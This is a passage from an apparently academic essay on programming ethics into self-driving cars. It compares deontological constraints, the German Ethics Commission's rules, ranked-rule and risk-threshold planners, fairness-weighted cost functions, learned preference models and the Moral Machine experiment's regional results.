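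Kantians disagree most when the pedestrians had the right of way and the passenger had not accepted any risk. Wright's fallback favours hitting the barrier, because endangering one person violates fewer rights than endangering two. Schmidt considers the passenger as innocent as the bystander, and holds that the car may not kill either of them to save others. Schmidt doesn't think a careful driver who hits a boy cycling out without warning has killed him in a morally relevant sense. The same would apply to a blameless car that braked and still hit the pedestrians. But this defence depends on the car being blameless. If it took the bend too fast to stop within the visible distance, whoever set its speed helped to create the danger.

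Probability is a problem for all these views. Kant's duty is not to kill, but a car's planner only ever chooses between risks, and Schmidt concedes that accounting for this would make the analysis much more complicated. If any risk to an innocent person broke the duty, the car could never drive. A complete ban on imposing risk would also be hard to defend if mounting the pavement carried a one-in-a-thousand risk to the bystander while braking was almost certain to kill both pedestrians. Equal freedom suggests a solution, since people could all agree to impose small risks on one another in order to travel. Someone would still have to decide how large a risk is too large, and on Wright's view that should be a public authority, not the manufacturer.

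## What would a car bound by fixed duties do?

A car bound by fixed duties would not take certain paths, however many lives they might save. Some of these duties come from Kant, but other deontologists start from more everyday convictions, such as that killing is worse than failing to save, or that a car should not involve bystanders in a crash.

### Keeping uninvolved people out of a crash

An engineer could write Hübner and White's ban on drawing uninvolved people into a crash as a constraint that compares each path with a default, such as braking in lane:

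reject path p if r_i(p) > r_i(default) for any protected person i

Here r_i(p) is person i's chance of death on path p. In the three-path case, mounting the pavement (path C) raises the bystander's chance of death from 0 to 0.5, so the car rejects it. The car would reject path C even if there were ten pedestrians in the lane.

Whether the constraint also protects the passenger depends on what "uninvolved" means. Hübner and White offer two definitions and don't choose between them. Under the first, uninvolved people are those who would be unaffected if the car took no action. If braking counts as taking no action, this definition covers the passenger as well as the bystander. The car must then reject the barrier too, which leaves only path A.

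Under the second definition, people are uninvolved if they can reasonably expect to be safe where they are and haven't accepted the dangers of traffic. This protects the bystander but not the passenger, so the car may still hit the barrier if that is the least harmful path.

The second definition draws on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In one of her trolley cases, the five people on the main track are workers who know the danger and are paid extra for it. The person on the side track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there with a guarantee of safety. Thomson thinks the mayor should not turn the trolley towards the picnicker. That seems right, but few people on a real road clearly fit either description. Pedestrians on a crossing have nearly as much reason to expect safety as people on the pavement, and a small child in the road hasn't accepted any risk at all.

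Hübner and White also argue that fixed constraints would make cars easier to predict and less dependent on uncertain estimates of harm. Their argument is most convincing for constraints that ban the car from whole areas, such as pavements and neighbouring lanes. But a car with that rule would not cross an empty pavement to avoid killing someone. The formula above would allow it to, provided the sensors could establish that the pavement was empty.

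### Does a programmed car do harm or allow it?

The first definition relies on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* illustrates this with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks his road, and he can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach hospital too late. Intuitively, Bob may not push the boulder in the first version but may drive past in the second, although in both he survives only if Victor dies.

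It is less clear how this applies to a car whose programmers made the decision months ago. Woollard thinks the duty not to do harm survives. Suppose a driverless car is rushing a passenger to hospital down a narrow road and a pedestrian is stuck in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die. Woollard argues that it must stop anyway. In Woollard's view, the simplest explanation is that running the pedestrian over would be doing harm, even with nobody driving. Some philosophers object that a car has no intentions and is more like an earthquake than an agent. Woollard replies that society could still decide to treat a car's behaviour as the act of the people responsible for it, much as it already does with drivers.

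The permission to allow harm is weaker for a driverless car. People may usually refuse to risk their own bodies for a stranger, but an empty car has no comparable claim to its own body. Writing "accelerate" also demands no more of programmers than writing "brake", since they have to write some instruction anyway. Woollard considers a case from the philosopher Geoff Keeling, in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd and an empty car could protect the crowd by ramming him. She leaves open whether killing him would be permissible. If it were, she thinks the law could require the car to do it without asking too much of anyone.

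A car with passengers is different, because it carries them into the danger. Woollard points out that nobody asks the passengers to do anything during the emergency. Their complaint would be that someone is harming them, so they are protected by a constraint against a particular way of doing harm rather than by a permission to refuse a sacrifice.

This leaves little support for braking in the three-path case. Woollard thinks that a driver who skids towards a pedestrian and fails to swerve does harm, even if the driver makes no movement. By that standard, a car that brakes and hits two pedestrians also does harm. The car is then like Foot's trolley driver, who does harm either way and should therefore harm fewer people.

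Hübner and White try to avoid this by comparing the programmer to a passer-by beside the switch, who would merely allow five deaths by leaving it alone. But somebody else set the trolley in motion, whereas the programmer helped to put the car on the road and has to specify what it does on the bend. Thomson's idea that the bystander has a stronger claim to safety therefore makes the ban on mounting the pavement easier to defend than the distinction between doing and allowing does.

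### The German Ethics Commission's rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) tried to turn duties like these into public policy. Germany's transport minister appointed it, and a former constitutional judge chaired it. It published 20 rules four years before Germany passed its law on autonomous driving.

Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. The commission admitted that following it could still injure people, for example if damage to a tanker caused an oil spill. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would work in most cases.

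Rule 8 states that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, it is unlawful for a driver to kill one person to save several others, but the driver isn't necessarily culpable. A court can consider the circumstances afterwards, but the commission doubted that a programmer could do so in advance.

Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender or physical condition. It also forbids offsetting, which means counting the death of some people as justified by the survival of others. The rule adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." It forbids people involved in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who are not.

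The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries are hard to reconcile. In a 2006 case about shooting down hijacked planes, Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commission thought programming a car was different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, gives the same explanation in *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich.

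But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency. A human driver can adopt a policy and decide separately how to act in an emergency, but a car carries out whatever its programmers wrote, so choosing its policy also decides how it will act. Code that minimises deaths is therefore acceptable on the commission's first argument but looks like offsetting when the car uses it.

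The first argument also requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". A rule that steers cars into barriers wouldn't meet this requirement, because it shifts danger towards people who travel mostly by car.

One way to reconcile the two sentences is to let the car reduce injuries only among people who are already in danger. A car that could not stop in time would move over within its lane if that meant hitting one pedestrian instead of two. The commission considered a similar rule for cases where several lives are already under threat. It found it reasonable to save as many as possible, but its members couldn't agree and asked for more research.

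In the three-path case, the German rules clearly exclude the pavement, but they give some support to both braking and the barrier. The commission wrote that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, and Lütge says that if a child appears on a cliff road, programmers may not send the driver over the edge, so the car can only brake. But Katznelson, in *The 21st Century Trolley*, asks whether passengers are always "involved in the generation of mobility risks". If they are, and the pedestrians are not, the last sentence of rule 9 seems to favour the barrier.

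The public may not share the commission's reluctance to compare numbers of victims. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed 184 people virtual-reality crashes from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and ran a second study with simpler animations. People judged human drivers and self-driving cars similarly on the whole, but their preference for minimising harm was stronger for the cars. This suggests that a government couldn't defend the ban on offsetting simply by saying that people want it, though it doesn't refute the ban, which is supposed to protect individuals even from a majority.

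### Cars with no ethics setting

Bracanović takes the German ban on offsetting further and concludes that cars should have no rule for choosing between lives. He rejects personal settings because he expects most people to choose selfishly. He rejects a mandatory setting because the state would make life-and-death moral decisions for its citizens. He also thinks both settings treat people merely as means.

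He accepts that a mandatory setting would save more lives. He claims only that having no setting is second best at preventing deaths and does much less moral damage. He argues that saving lives isn't always enough by pointing to torturing kidnappers and paying ransoms, which many people reject even when they might save someone.

The claim to second place doesn't hold in every case. In the three-path case, a car with no ethics setting brakes in its lane, the path with the most expected deaths (1.0). A selfish car would avoid only the barrier, since its passenger is equally safe on the other two paths. If it then chose between those two by expected harm, it would mount the pavement, with 0.5 expected deaths. Few people would call the selfish car morally better, but it would be expected to kill fewer people than the car with no setting.

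Braking in lane is also a choice, because an engineer who installs an "always brake" rule after seeing the three-path table knows that the car will endanger the two pedestrians.

Bracanović could reply that "always brake" doesn't mention people, so nobody has chosen the pedestrians to die. That does distinguish it from a rule that compares passengers with pedestrians. But a rule to always swerve left, or to take a random path, doesn't mention people either. If braking is better than those, it must be for some other reason, such as being predictable or usually reducing the force of the crash.

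His objection about autonomy also applies to braking. Passengers in a car that can only brake have no more say in the emergency than passengers in a car that minimises deaths. If the government banned ethics settings to prevent selfish ones, it would impose a single answer on everybody, which is what he dislikes about the mandatory setting.

### Ranked rules

A constraint can also rule out every path a car could take, as "never endanger anyone" would with all three paths here. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a design from the self-driving company nuTonomy that avoids this problem because its planner never rules a path out. Each path gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with 0 for full compliance, and a "rulebook" puts the rules in order of priority.

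With a complete order, the planner compares two paths on the top rule first and uses the second only if they tie, and so on down the list. This is called a lexicographic order because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary. nuTonomy's researchers rank avoiding a collision above staying behind a double white line, so the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle. In another example, they rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that a third party causes, so the car hits the object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. That order may be legally wise, but it wouldn't always be the safest.

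The three-path case needs only three rules, each telling the car to minimise the risk to one group. The result depends on the order of the rules.

| First priority | Second priority | Third priority | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Pedestrians | Passenger | B: barrier |
| Bystander | Passenger | Pedestrians | A: brake in lane |
| Pedestrians | Bystander | Passenger | B: barrier |
| Pedestrians | Passenger | Bystander | C: pavement |
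| Passenger | Bystander | Pedestrians | A: brake in lane |
| Passenger | Pedestrians | Bystander | C: pavement |

The car chooses each path under two of the six orders. The exact risks don't affect its choice because each path endangers only one group, so it would choose the same way whether the barrier had a 0.9 or a 0.01 chance of killing the passenger. Ignoring totals is therefore not enough to make a ranked list deontological. Putting the passenger first makes the car selfish, and a deontologist still has to justify the order.

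Rules can also share a rank. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares paths that break equally important rules by their largest violation. With this method, making each person's safety a separate rule of the same rank is one way to program a car not to add up lives. Braking (path A) would score 0.5, because neither pedestrian has more than a 0.5 chance of dying. The pavement (path C) would also score 0.5 and the barrier (path B) 0.4, so the car would hit the barrier. If the barrier were slightly more dangerous than the other two paths, braking and the pavement would tie for best, even though braking endangers twice as many people.

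Planners that follow ranked rules already work in simulation. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes one that drives through recorded traffic from Waymo's public dataset, planning four seconds ahead and updating its plan every tenth of a second. In one scenario, a car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The planner changes into a free lane and passes the car, while an earlier ranked-rule method stays stuck behind it.

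### How much risk breaks a duty?

Strict ranking is awkward when the scores are probabilities. Two paths will rarely have exactly the same estimated risk for a bystander, so the car will almost always choose by the top rule alone, even when the risks differ by only one in a billion.

Any absolute duty raises the same problem. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to apply a ban on a kind of act when nobody is sure whether a particular act falls under it.

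The first is to forbid any act with the slightest chance of breaking the duty. This would end driving, as Kant's duty not to kill would, because even a ten-mile trip had about a one-in-nine-million chance of involving a death at the 2013 American rate.

The second is to apply the ban only when the outcome is certain. A planner's estimates are almost never certain, so the duty would hardly ever affect what the car did.

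The third is to set a threshold and forbid only acts with a higher risk. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, builds this into ranked rules by replacing each rule's risk with its excess over a threshold:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Paths with a risk below a rule's threshold all have an excess of 0, so they tie and the next rule determines the choice. Suppose the rules put the bystander's safety first, then the pedestrians', then the passenger's, and the threshold for the bystander is one in a thousand. If the pavement is wide and steering on to it has a one-in-two-thousand chance of killing the bystander, the car will do so. If the chance is one in five hundred, the car will hit the barrier instead and give its passenger a 0.4 chance of dying. A planner with a brief view round a bend can't reliably tell those two risks to the bystander apart.

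Engineers also have to decide how to measure the risk. Wongpiromsarn's method allows each rule to use the average outcome, the worst possible outcome, or the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. A worst-case measure would bring back the first problem, because the worst possible outcome of almost any path is a death.

Huemer objects to thresholds because acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If the threshold is one in a million, the ten-mile trip is permissible. But a company whose cars make a million such trips has about a one-in-ten chance of being involved in a death, so the same duty seems to forbid running the fleet even though it permits each trip. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials, where courts that convict on less than total certainty will eventually punish an innocent person, even if every verdict was reasonable.

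Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that deontological duties protect people one at a time. On their view, there is no need to add together small risks to different people, because no individual faces the total. This is a good answer for a million trips past a million strangers, but it helps less with somebody who crosses the same busy road every day, because those risks all fall on one person and will eventually add up to more than any fixed threshold.

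The duty not to kill doesn't determine whether the threshold should be one in a thousand or one in a million. Whoever sets it has to estimate how many deaths it would allow and prevent, which is the kind of calculation the duty was supposed to rule out. A stricter threshold for bystanders protects people on the pavement, but more cars will then brake and still hit the pedestrians in front of them, or drive their passengers into barriers.

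## Does programming favour moral principles that can be counted?

Choosing a risk threshold turns part of a deontological design into arithmetic. This may reflect a wider problem with moral transfer, which means building a moral principle into software so that a machine can make the decision. If principles based on counting deaths and injuries are easier to program than others, engineers may build them into cars even if nobody has decided that they are right.

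### The case for a bias towards counting

Planners like the one Geisslinger and colleagues built select the path with the lowest cost, so a moral principle can affect what the car does only through the cost function or a constraint.

Deaths and injuries can be counted, so they fit into a cost function with little extra work. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) call an instruction to "minimize casualties" straightforward to write, although they think it misses much of what people care about. Decision theorists have already formalised utilitarianism as maximising expected total utility, as Fisher, List and colleagues point out in *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar of philosophers and computer scientists.

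Other moral terms need interpretation before they can be programmed. Arvan's *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* gives the example of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. To program it, somebody would have to settle what "use", "humanity" and "merely as a means" cover, and Kant scholars still disagree. Some think the rule requires people's actual consent, some think possible consent is enough, and others ask what people would agree to from an impartial standpoint.

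Companies also have to test their cars. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that testing a car that learns from experience would require a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, which nobody has found. Casualty figures are at least precise. A manufacturer can simulate a million crashes and report the expected deaths to a regulator, and later to a court, but it would find it much harder to demonstrate that a car had respected somebody.

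Programming can favour principles that can be counted even if no engineer is a utilitarian. Suppose a company's specification says that a new car should minimise injuries and respect everyone on the road. A year later, the injury goal will probably have a formula, tests and a target, while the goal of respect may still be only a sentence in the introduction. If the two conflict, the car will follow the one that engineers have implemented.

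This account of how engineering projects go is believable, but it predicts utilitarian cars only if utilitarian principles are the easiest to measure, which they often aren't.

### A cost function can contain a duty

A planner that minimises a number isn't necessarily minimising harm. In the three-path case, an engineer could add 10 points to any path that enters the pavement. Braking would then score 1.0, the barrier 0.4 and the pavement 10.5. If there were no barrier, the car would brake rather than endanger the bystander, even though braking has more expected deaths. It would enter the pavement only if there were more than 21 pedestrians in the lane, each with a 0.5 chance of dying. A constraint against entering the pavement would rule that path out however many pedestrians there were.

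Philosophers have long debated whether every moral theory can be rewritten as a ranking of consequences. Fisher and colleagues' seminar concluded that this method has limits. Almost any theory can be rewritten this way if "consequences" can include facts such as whether the act broke a promise, but then the rewriting is trivial and doesn't help anyone program the theory. The pavement penalty has the same weakness, because it makes the car obey a duty only if an engineer already knows which paths the duty forbids.

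The optional Kantian rule that Mbrice and colleagues wrote for their software is about as short as their utilitarian one. The utilitarian rule subtracts points in proportion to the number of pedestrians hit. The Kantian rule is meant to stop the car from using pedestrians as a means of saving others, so it subtracts 100 points if the car swerves and hits anyone.

But the Kantian code checks only whether the car swerved and whether it hit somebody. It penalises a car that swerves away from five people and hits a sixth, even though hitting the sixth is only a side effect, but it doesn't penalise a car that drives straight into the five. So programming a duty is easy, but this one is a duty not to swerve into people, which isn't the duty Kant had in mind.

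A rule can also be easier to test than a goal such as minimising total harm. Fisher and colleagues note that if engineers express a machine's moral reasoning in symbolic logic, they can in principle use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software behaves as intended. An engineer might prove that a planner never chooses a path across a kerb it has detected. Proving that the car minimises harm would be much harder, because harm depends on how other people move and how badly a collision would injure them.

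Existing designs don't look especially utilitarian either. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, report that most approaches fix a system's ethics at the design stage, often as rules, priority schemes or a single chosen theory. If programming strongly favoured principles that can be counted, fixed rules should be less common. The paper is only weak evidence about commercial cars, because it covers autonomous systems in general and its main example is a drone.

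### Duties in formal logic

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson express duties in quantified modal logic, which has symbols for "everyone" and "possibly". One of their principles, a version of Kant's universal-law test, is that a person's reasons must still make sense if everyone acted on them. Their example is somebody who steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, shops would tighten their security and nobody would get away with it, so the theft fails the test.

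In symbols, if agent a does action A for reasons C, the action passes only if:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", ∀x means "for everyone", and ∧ means "and". The arrow means that a person takes the reasons to justify the action. The thief would have to believe that everyone could act on these reasons while the reasons still applied to the thief. The formula includes no count of deaths, injuries or any other harm.

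Kim and colleagues think duties like this suit software because a rule for a machine already has the form "if these are the facts, do this". They say generating the tests automatically would be fairly straightforward for programmers, though less so for their utilitarian test.

The utilitarian test would be harder to program because it involves comparing several actions, whereas the test for the watch thief involves only one. Their example is a driver who pulls out of a side road without waiting for a gap. In some places, other drivers expect this and make room, while in others it is likely to cause a crash. Pulling out passes the utilitarian test only if it has at least as much expected benefit as every other acceptable action, so the programmer has to estimate the benefit of each one.

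As with Powers's Kantian machine, the result still depends on how someone describes the action and on facts such as how shops would react, but it doesn't have to depend on a casualty count.

### Nobody programs the whole of utilitarianism

"Happiness" needs as much interpretation as "merely as a means". Arvan lists several views of what happiness is, including pleasure, getting what one wants, getting what one would want if better informed, and having things that are good for everyone. An engineer who programs a car to count deaths replaces happiness with something easier to count, without choosing between these views.

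A machine can't calculate every effect of its choices because, as participants in Fisher and colleagues' seminar pointed out, it has neither complete information nor unlimited computing power. They asked whether rule-based approaches might therefore outperform ones that try to find the best outcome. A utilitarian can reply that the machine should find the best option it can within its limits. That's reasonable, but somebody then has to decide which effects the machine may ignore.

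Even counting people is difficult. Hölzer reports that current systems can't reliably detect age or gender, and can't always tell how many people are present. Suppose one of the two pedestrians in the three-path case is hidden behind the other. The planner would then give braking a score of 0.5 instead of 1.0. If there were no barrier, braking would tie with the pavement, and the car might brake and hit both pedestrians because it had detected only one. Sensors also detect small people less reliably, so they may miss children more often than adults.

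Engineers can therefore program only a proxy, such as the expected casualties among detected people over the next few seconds. It may be a good proxy, but utilitarians have their own reasons to object to it, and its popularity with engineers wouldn't show that programming favours utilitarianism.

### Fairness as a number

Fairness can go into a cost function too. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner uses five principles, only one of which is utilitarian.

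| Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| Lowest overall risk | The average risk to all detected road users |
| Equal treatment | The average difference in risk between each pair of road users |
| Priority for the worst-off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | A discount on the risk to people who helped to create the danger |
| Maximum acceptable risk | A limit that the car may exceed only if it has no better path |

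The limit works before the scoring, by sorting paths into those that are acceptable and those that are a last resort. For example, the car stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would exceed the limit. The other four principles form the risk part of the score:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility discount

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each principle matters. Risk here means a person's expected harm. The harm estimate is based on American crash data and depends largely on how much the collision would change that person's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car.

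An invented example with four road users shows how fairness can change the car's choice. The first path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.10 and everyone else none, and the second gives all four a risk of 0.03. A utilitarian planner would take the first path because its total risk is lower, 0.10 against 0.12. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, with equal weights, the average and inequality terms add up to 0.075 for the first path (0.025 + 0.05) and 0.03 for the second (0.03 + 0). If the worst possible harm is the same on both paths and nobody is responsible for the danger, this planner would take the second path.

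The same formula can give an absurd result when there are only two road users. If one has a risk of 0.10 and the other has none, the path scores 0.15 (an average of 0.05 plus a difference of 0.10). If both have a risk of 0.10, it scores only 0.10. All else being equal, the planner would therefore choose the path that also endangers the second person, although this helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. An engineer who noticed the problem could prevent it in this example by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

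Responsibility is harder to express as a number. The planner discounts the risk to someone who breaks a traffic rule, and gives every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility because of the danger its mass creates. The discount never reaches 100%, because the car would then ignore that person's safety. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs morally from one running for their life. A planner can work out that both pedestrians broke the same rule, but it can't work out their reasons.

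The researchers also ran a standard planner that ignored risk in their 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They found that taking risk into account lowered it for every group. But they gave the principles equal weights only as an example, and left responsibility out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They didn't compare the results with those of a planner that used average risk alone, so it isn't clear whether the fairness terms explain why pedestrians and cyclists were safer than with the selfish planner.

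Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) later asked, in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, whose estimate of the risk should count. They point out that a car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have calculated that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver can't predict what it will do. So their planner estimates each risk twice, once for the car and once from the other road user's point of view. They compared three settings: an egoistic one that counts only the car's risk, an altruistic one that counts only the risk to others, and a collective one that counts both.

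The researchers ran 683 scenarios, mostly at T-junctions, under each setting. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk because it put so much of the danger on the car. As in the earlier study, the other road users didn't react to the car. The researchers also had to assume how uncertain other drivers would be about the car's movements, since models of this are still at an early stage.

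Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the earlier planner for ignoring differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This seems unfair, because the earlier planner's harm formula already gives the pedestrian a much larger change of speed than the car. Their criticism about uncertainty is stronger. Their own collective setting adds up everyone's risk with equal weight and has no separate term for fairness, so in that respect it is closer to utilitarianism than the planner they criticise.

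### Rigid, flexible and learned terms

Arvan thinks programmers face a dilemma when they define moral terms. If the definitions are rigid, the machine will sometimes behave in ways that almost everyone rejects. For example, if a programmer interprets Kant's rule as a ban on ever being the first to use physical force, the machine could never drag somebody off an unsafe bridge. Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because people disagree about what the exceptions should be.

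Counting lives can be just as rigid. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot at the scene of a car crash rescues a detective instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower. Arvan thinks the problem is less the principle than applying any principle so mechanically.

If programmers leave the terms flexible instead, the machine may interpret them in a way that excuses something terrible. Arvan imagines a psychopath who watches an enemy drown and reasons that failing to help someone isn't killing them. Similarly, software that could define "killing" for itself might classify braking but still hitting two pedestrians as merely letting them die. Some philosophers would agree with that classification, so the mistake is hard to rule out in advance.

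The remaining option is to let the machine learn what moral terms mean from people's behaviour. Arvan expects it to learn their failings too, and perhaps make them worse. He proposes instead that machines copy how people settle such questions, by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another. A car on a bend has no time for that, but the public and regulators could negotiate beforehand and revise the car's rules after a bad crash. The rules would still be rigid in the moment, but rigidity matters less on a road, where other people need to predict what the car will do.

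Rigid definitions cause trouble for every moral theory, but more for some than for others. People almost always agree on whether somebody has died, but they often disagree on whether somebody has been treated merely as a means.

### Does learned driving avoid the problem?

A car that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write down a principle. Fisher and colleagues explain that this kind of training requires only a large enough set of moral problems with the right answers attached. It therefore matters less that "respect" is hard to turn into a formula.

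People also disagree about the right answers, and a trained system may not be able to explain what it does. It can pick up people's bad habits too. Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks.

Mbrice and colleagues tried training software on moral preferences. Their "Ethical Decision Head" would take over from a car's normal driving software when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and choose whether to keep going, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 crash scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. In every scenario, the correct utilitarian answer was the option that hit the fewest pedestrians, and the correct "Kantian" answer was to keep going.

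Two people from a college, neither of whom had studied ethics, compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which gives each action a score. The model assumes that the chance of a person preferring outcome A to outcome B is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The driving program then trained for two million steps. This learned score made up 70% of its reward, and basic safety rules made up the other 30%.

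The program chose the utilitarian answer in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human preferences and trained it directly on the outcomes of the scenarios, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the two people had rewarded inaction and self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the program had learned these preferences.

The results don't support that conclusion well. The program trained on human preferences never swerved left, although this was the correct answer in half the scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction might explain why it avoided swerving, but not why it would swerve right and never left. A fault in the training seems at least as likely an explanation. The researchers warn that two people are too few to show what humans in general prefer.

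The Kantian version learned its answer reliably, but the answer was the same in every scenario, so a program that ignored the scenario would have done equally well. Mbrice and colleagues therefore treat this result only as a check that their software worked. The experiment can't show that either theory is easier to learn, because it reduced Kantian ethics to that one answer.

Learned driving weakens the argument that programming favours counting, at least at the design stage. Training still minimises a number, but that number can measure how closely the car imitates good drivers instead of how many people it would hurt. The pressure to count returns when the company decides whether the car is ready for the road. A regulator with no written principle to inspect would have to rely even more on what the car does, and crash and injury rates are the obvious measures. These rates could then determine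 which version of the software the company keeps.

### What is easiest to measure?

Programming pulls designers towards what they can measure, but that doesn't necessarily favour utilitarianism. Checking whether a car braked or stayed in its lane is easier than estimating anyone's chance of dying, so a designer who wanted only a rule that was easy to test would probably choose one about the car's own movements.

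Hölzer similarly argues that cars should normally brake instead of swerving. He looks at crash dilemmas from an engineer's point of view, considering what a car can detect and what a regulator could put into practice. In the three-path case, braking without swerving is the option with the most expected deaths.

The pull towards what can be counted also affects how designers handle ideas they can't measure directly. On some Kantian views, the car may steer into the barrier only if its passenger has accepted that risk. No sensor can detect whether someone has accepted a risk, but an app can record that a passenger ticked a box. The tick is easy to store and show to a court, even if the passenger never read the terms.

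## Should the setting vary by region?

Designers can also consider what the public wants. If people in Japan and Mexico disagree about whom a car should save in a crash, their governments could argue for different ethics settings. Most of the evidence for such differences comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save.

### The Moral Machine experiment

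The Moral Machine site opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each dilemma showed a car that could not avoid killing somebody, for example because its brakes had failed. Users had to choose whether the car stayed on course or swerved. Each option killed a different group of one to five characters, from a cast of 20 that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Users couldn't tell the car to choose at random or to ignore who the characters were.

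Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six comparisons twice each: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, high or low social status, fit or large, and women or men. The site also randomised three other features of every dilemma, which supplied the remaining comparisons: which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site could generate about 26 million different dilemmas.

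This random mixing allowed the researchers to separate the effects of the nine features. Children were as likely as old people to be jaywalking, for instance, so a preference for law-abiding pedestrians wouldn't show up as a preference for children. The effect of age is then a difference between two averages:

effect of age = P(saved | young) − P(saved | old)

Here P(saved | young) is the probability that users saved a young group, averaged over all the other features. An effect of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean that users always saved the young. The effect was 0.49. If every age dilemma sets a young group against an old one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so users saved the young group about 75% of the time.

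Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine effects.

| Users tended to save | Rather than | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 |
| The young | The old | 0.49 |
| Pedestrians crossing legally | Jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of higher status | People of lower status | 0.35 |
| Fit people | Large people | 0.16 |
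| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| Those who survive if the car stays on course | Those who survive if it swerves | 0.06 |

Nearly half a million users also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference. For example, men also favoured saving women, but less strongly than women did.

### How much do countries differ?

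Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then used a clustering method that repeatedly merges the most similar countries and groups, and found three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

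Users in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving the young, while Southern users had a stronger one. The preference for saving high-status people followed the same pattern. Southern users also cared less about saving humans over pets and more about saving women and fit people. The clusters hardly differed on whether to favour pedestrians over passengers, or law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers.

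The clusters differ mostly in the strength of a preference and seldom in its direction, so Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, overstated the disagreement when he told Maxmen, in *Self-driving car dilemmas reveal that moral choices are not universal*, that the data show "there are no universal rules". In Awad and colleagues' plots, the effect of saving more characters lies between roughly 0.4 and 0.6 for most countries, which means users chose the larger group about 70% of the time at the low end and 80% at the high end. The preference for women comes closest to an exception, since users showed it in nearly all countries but not all.

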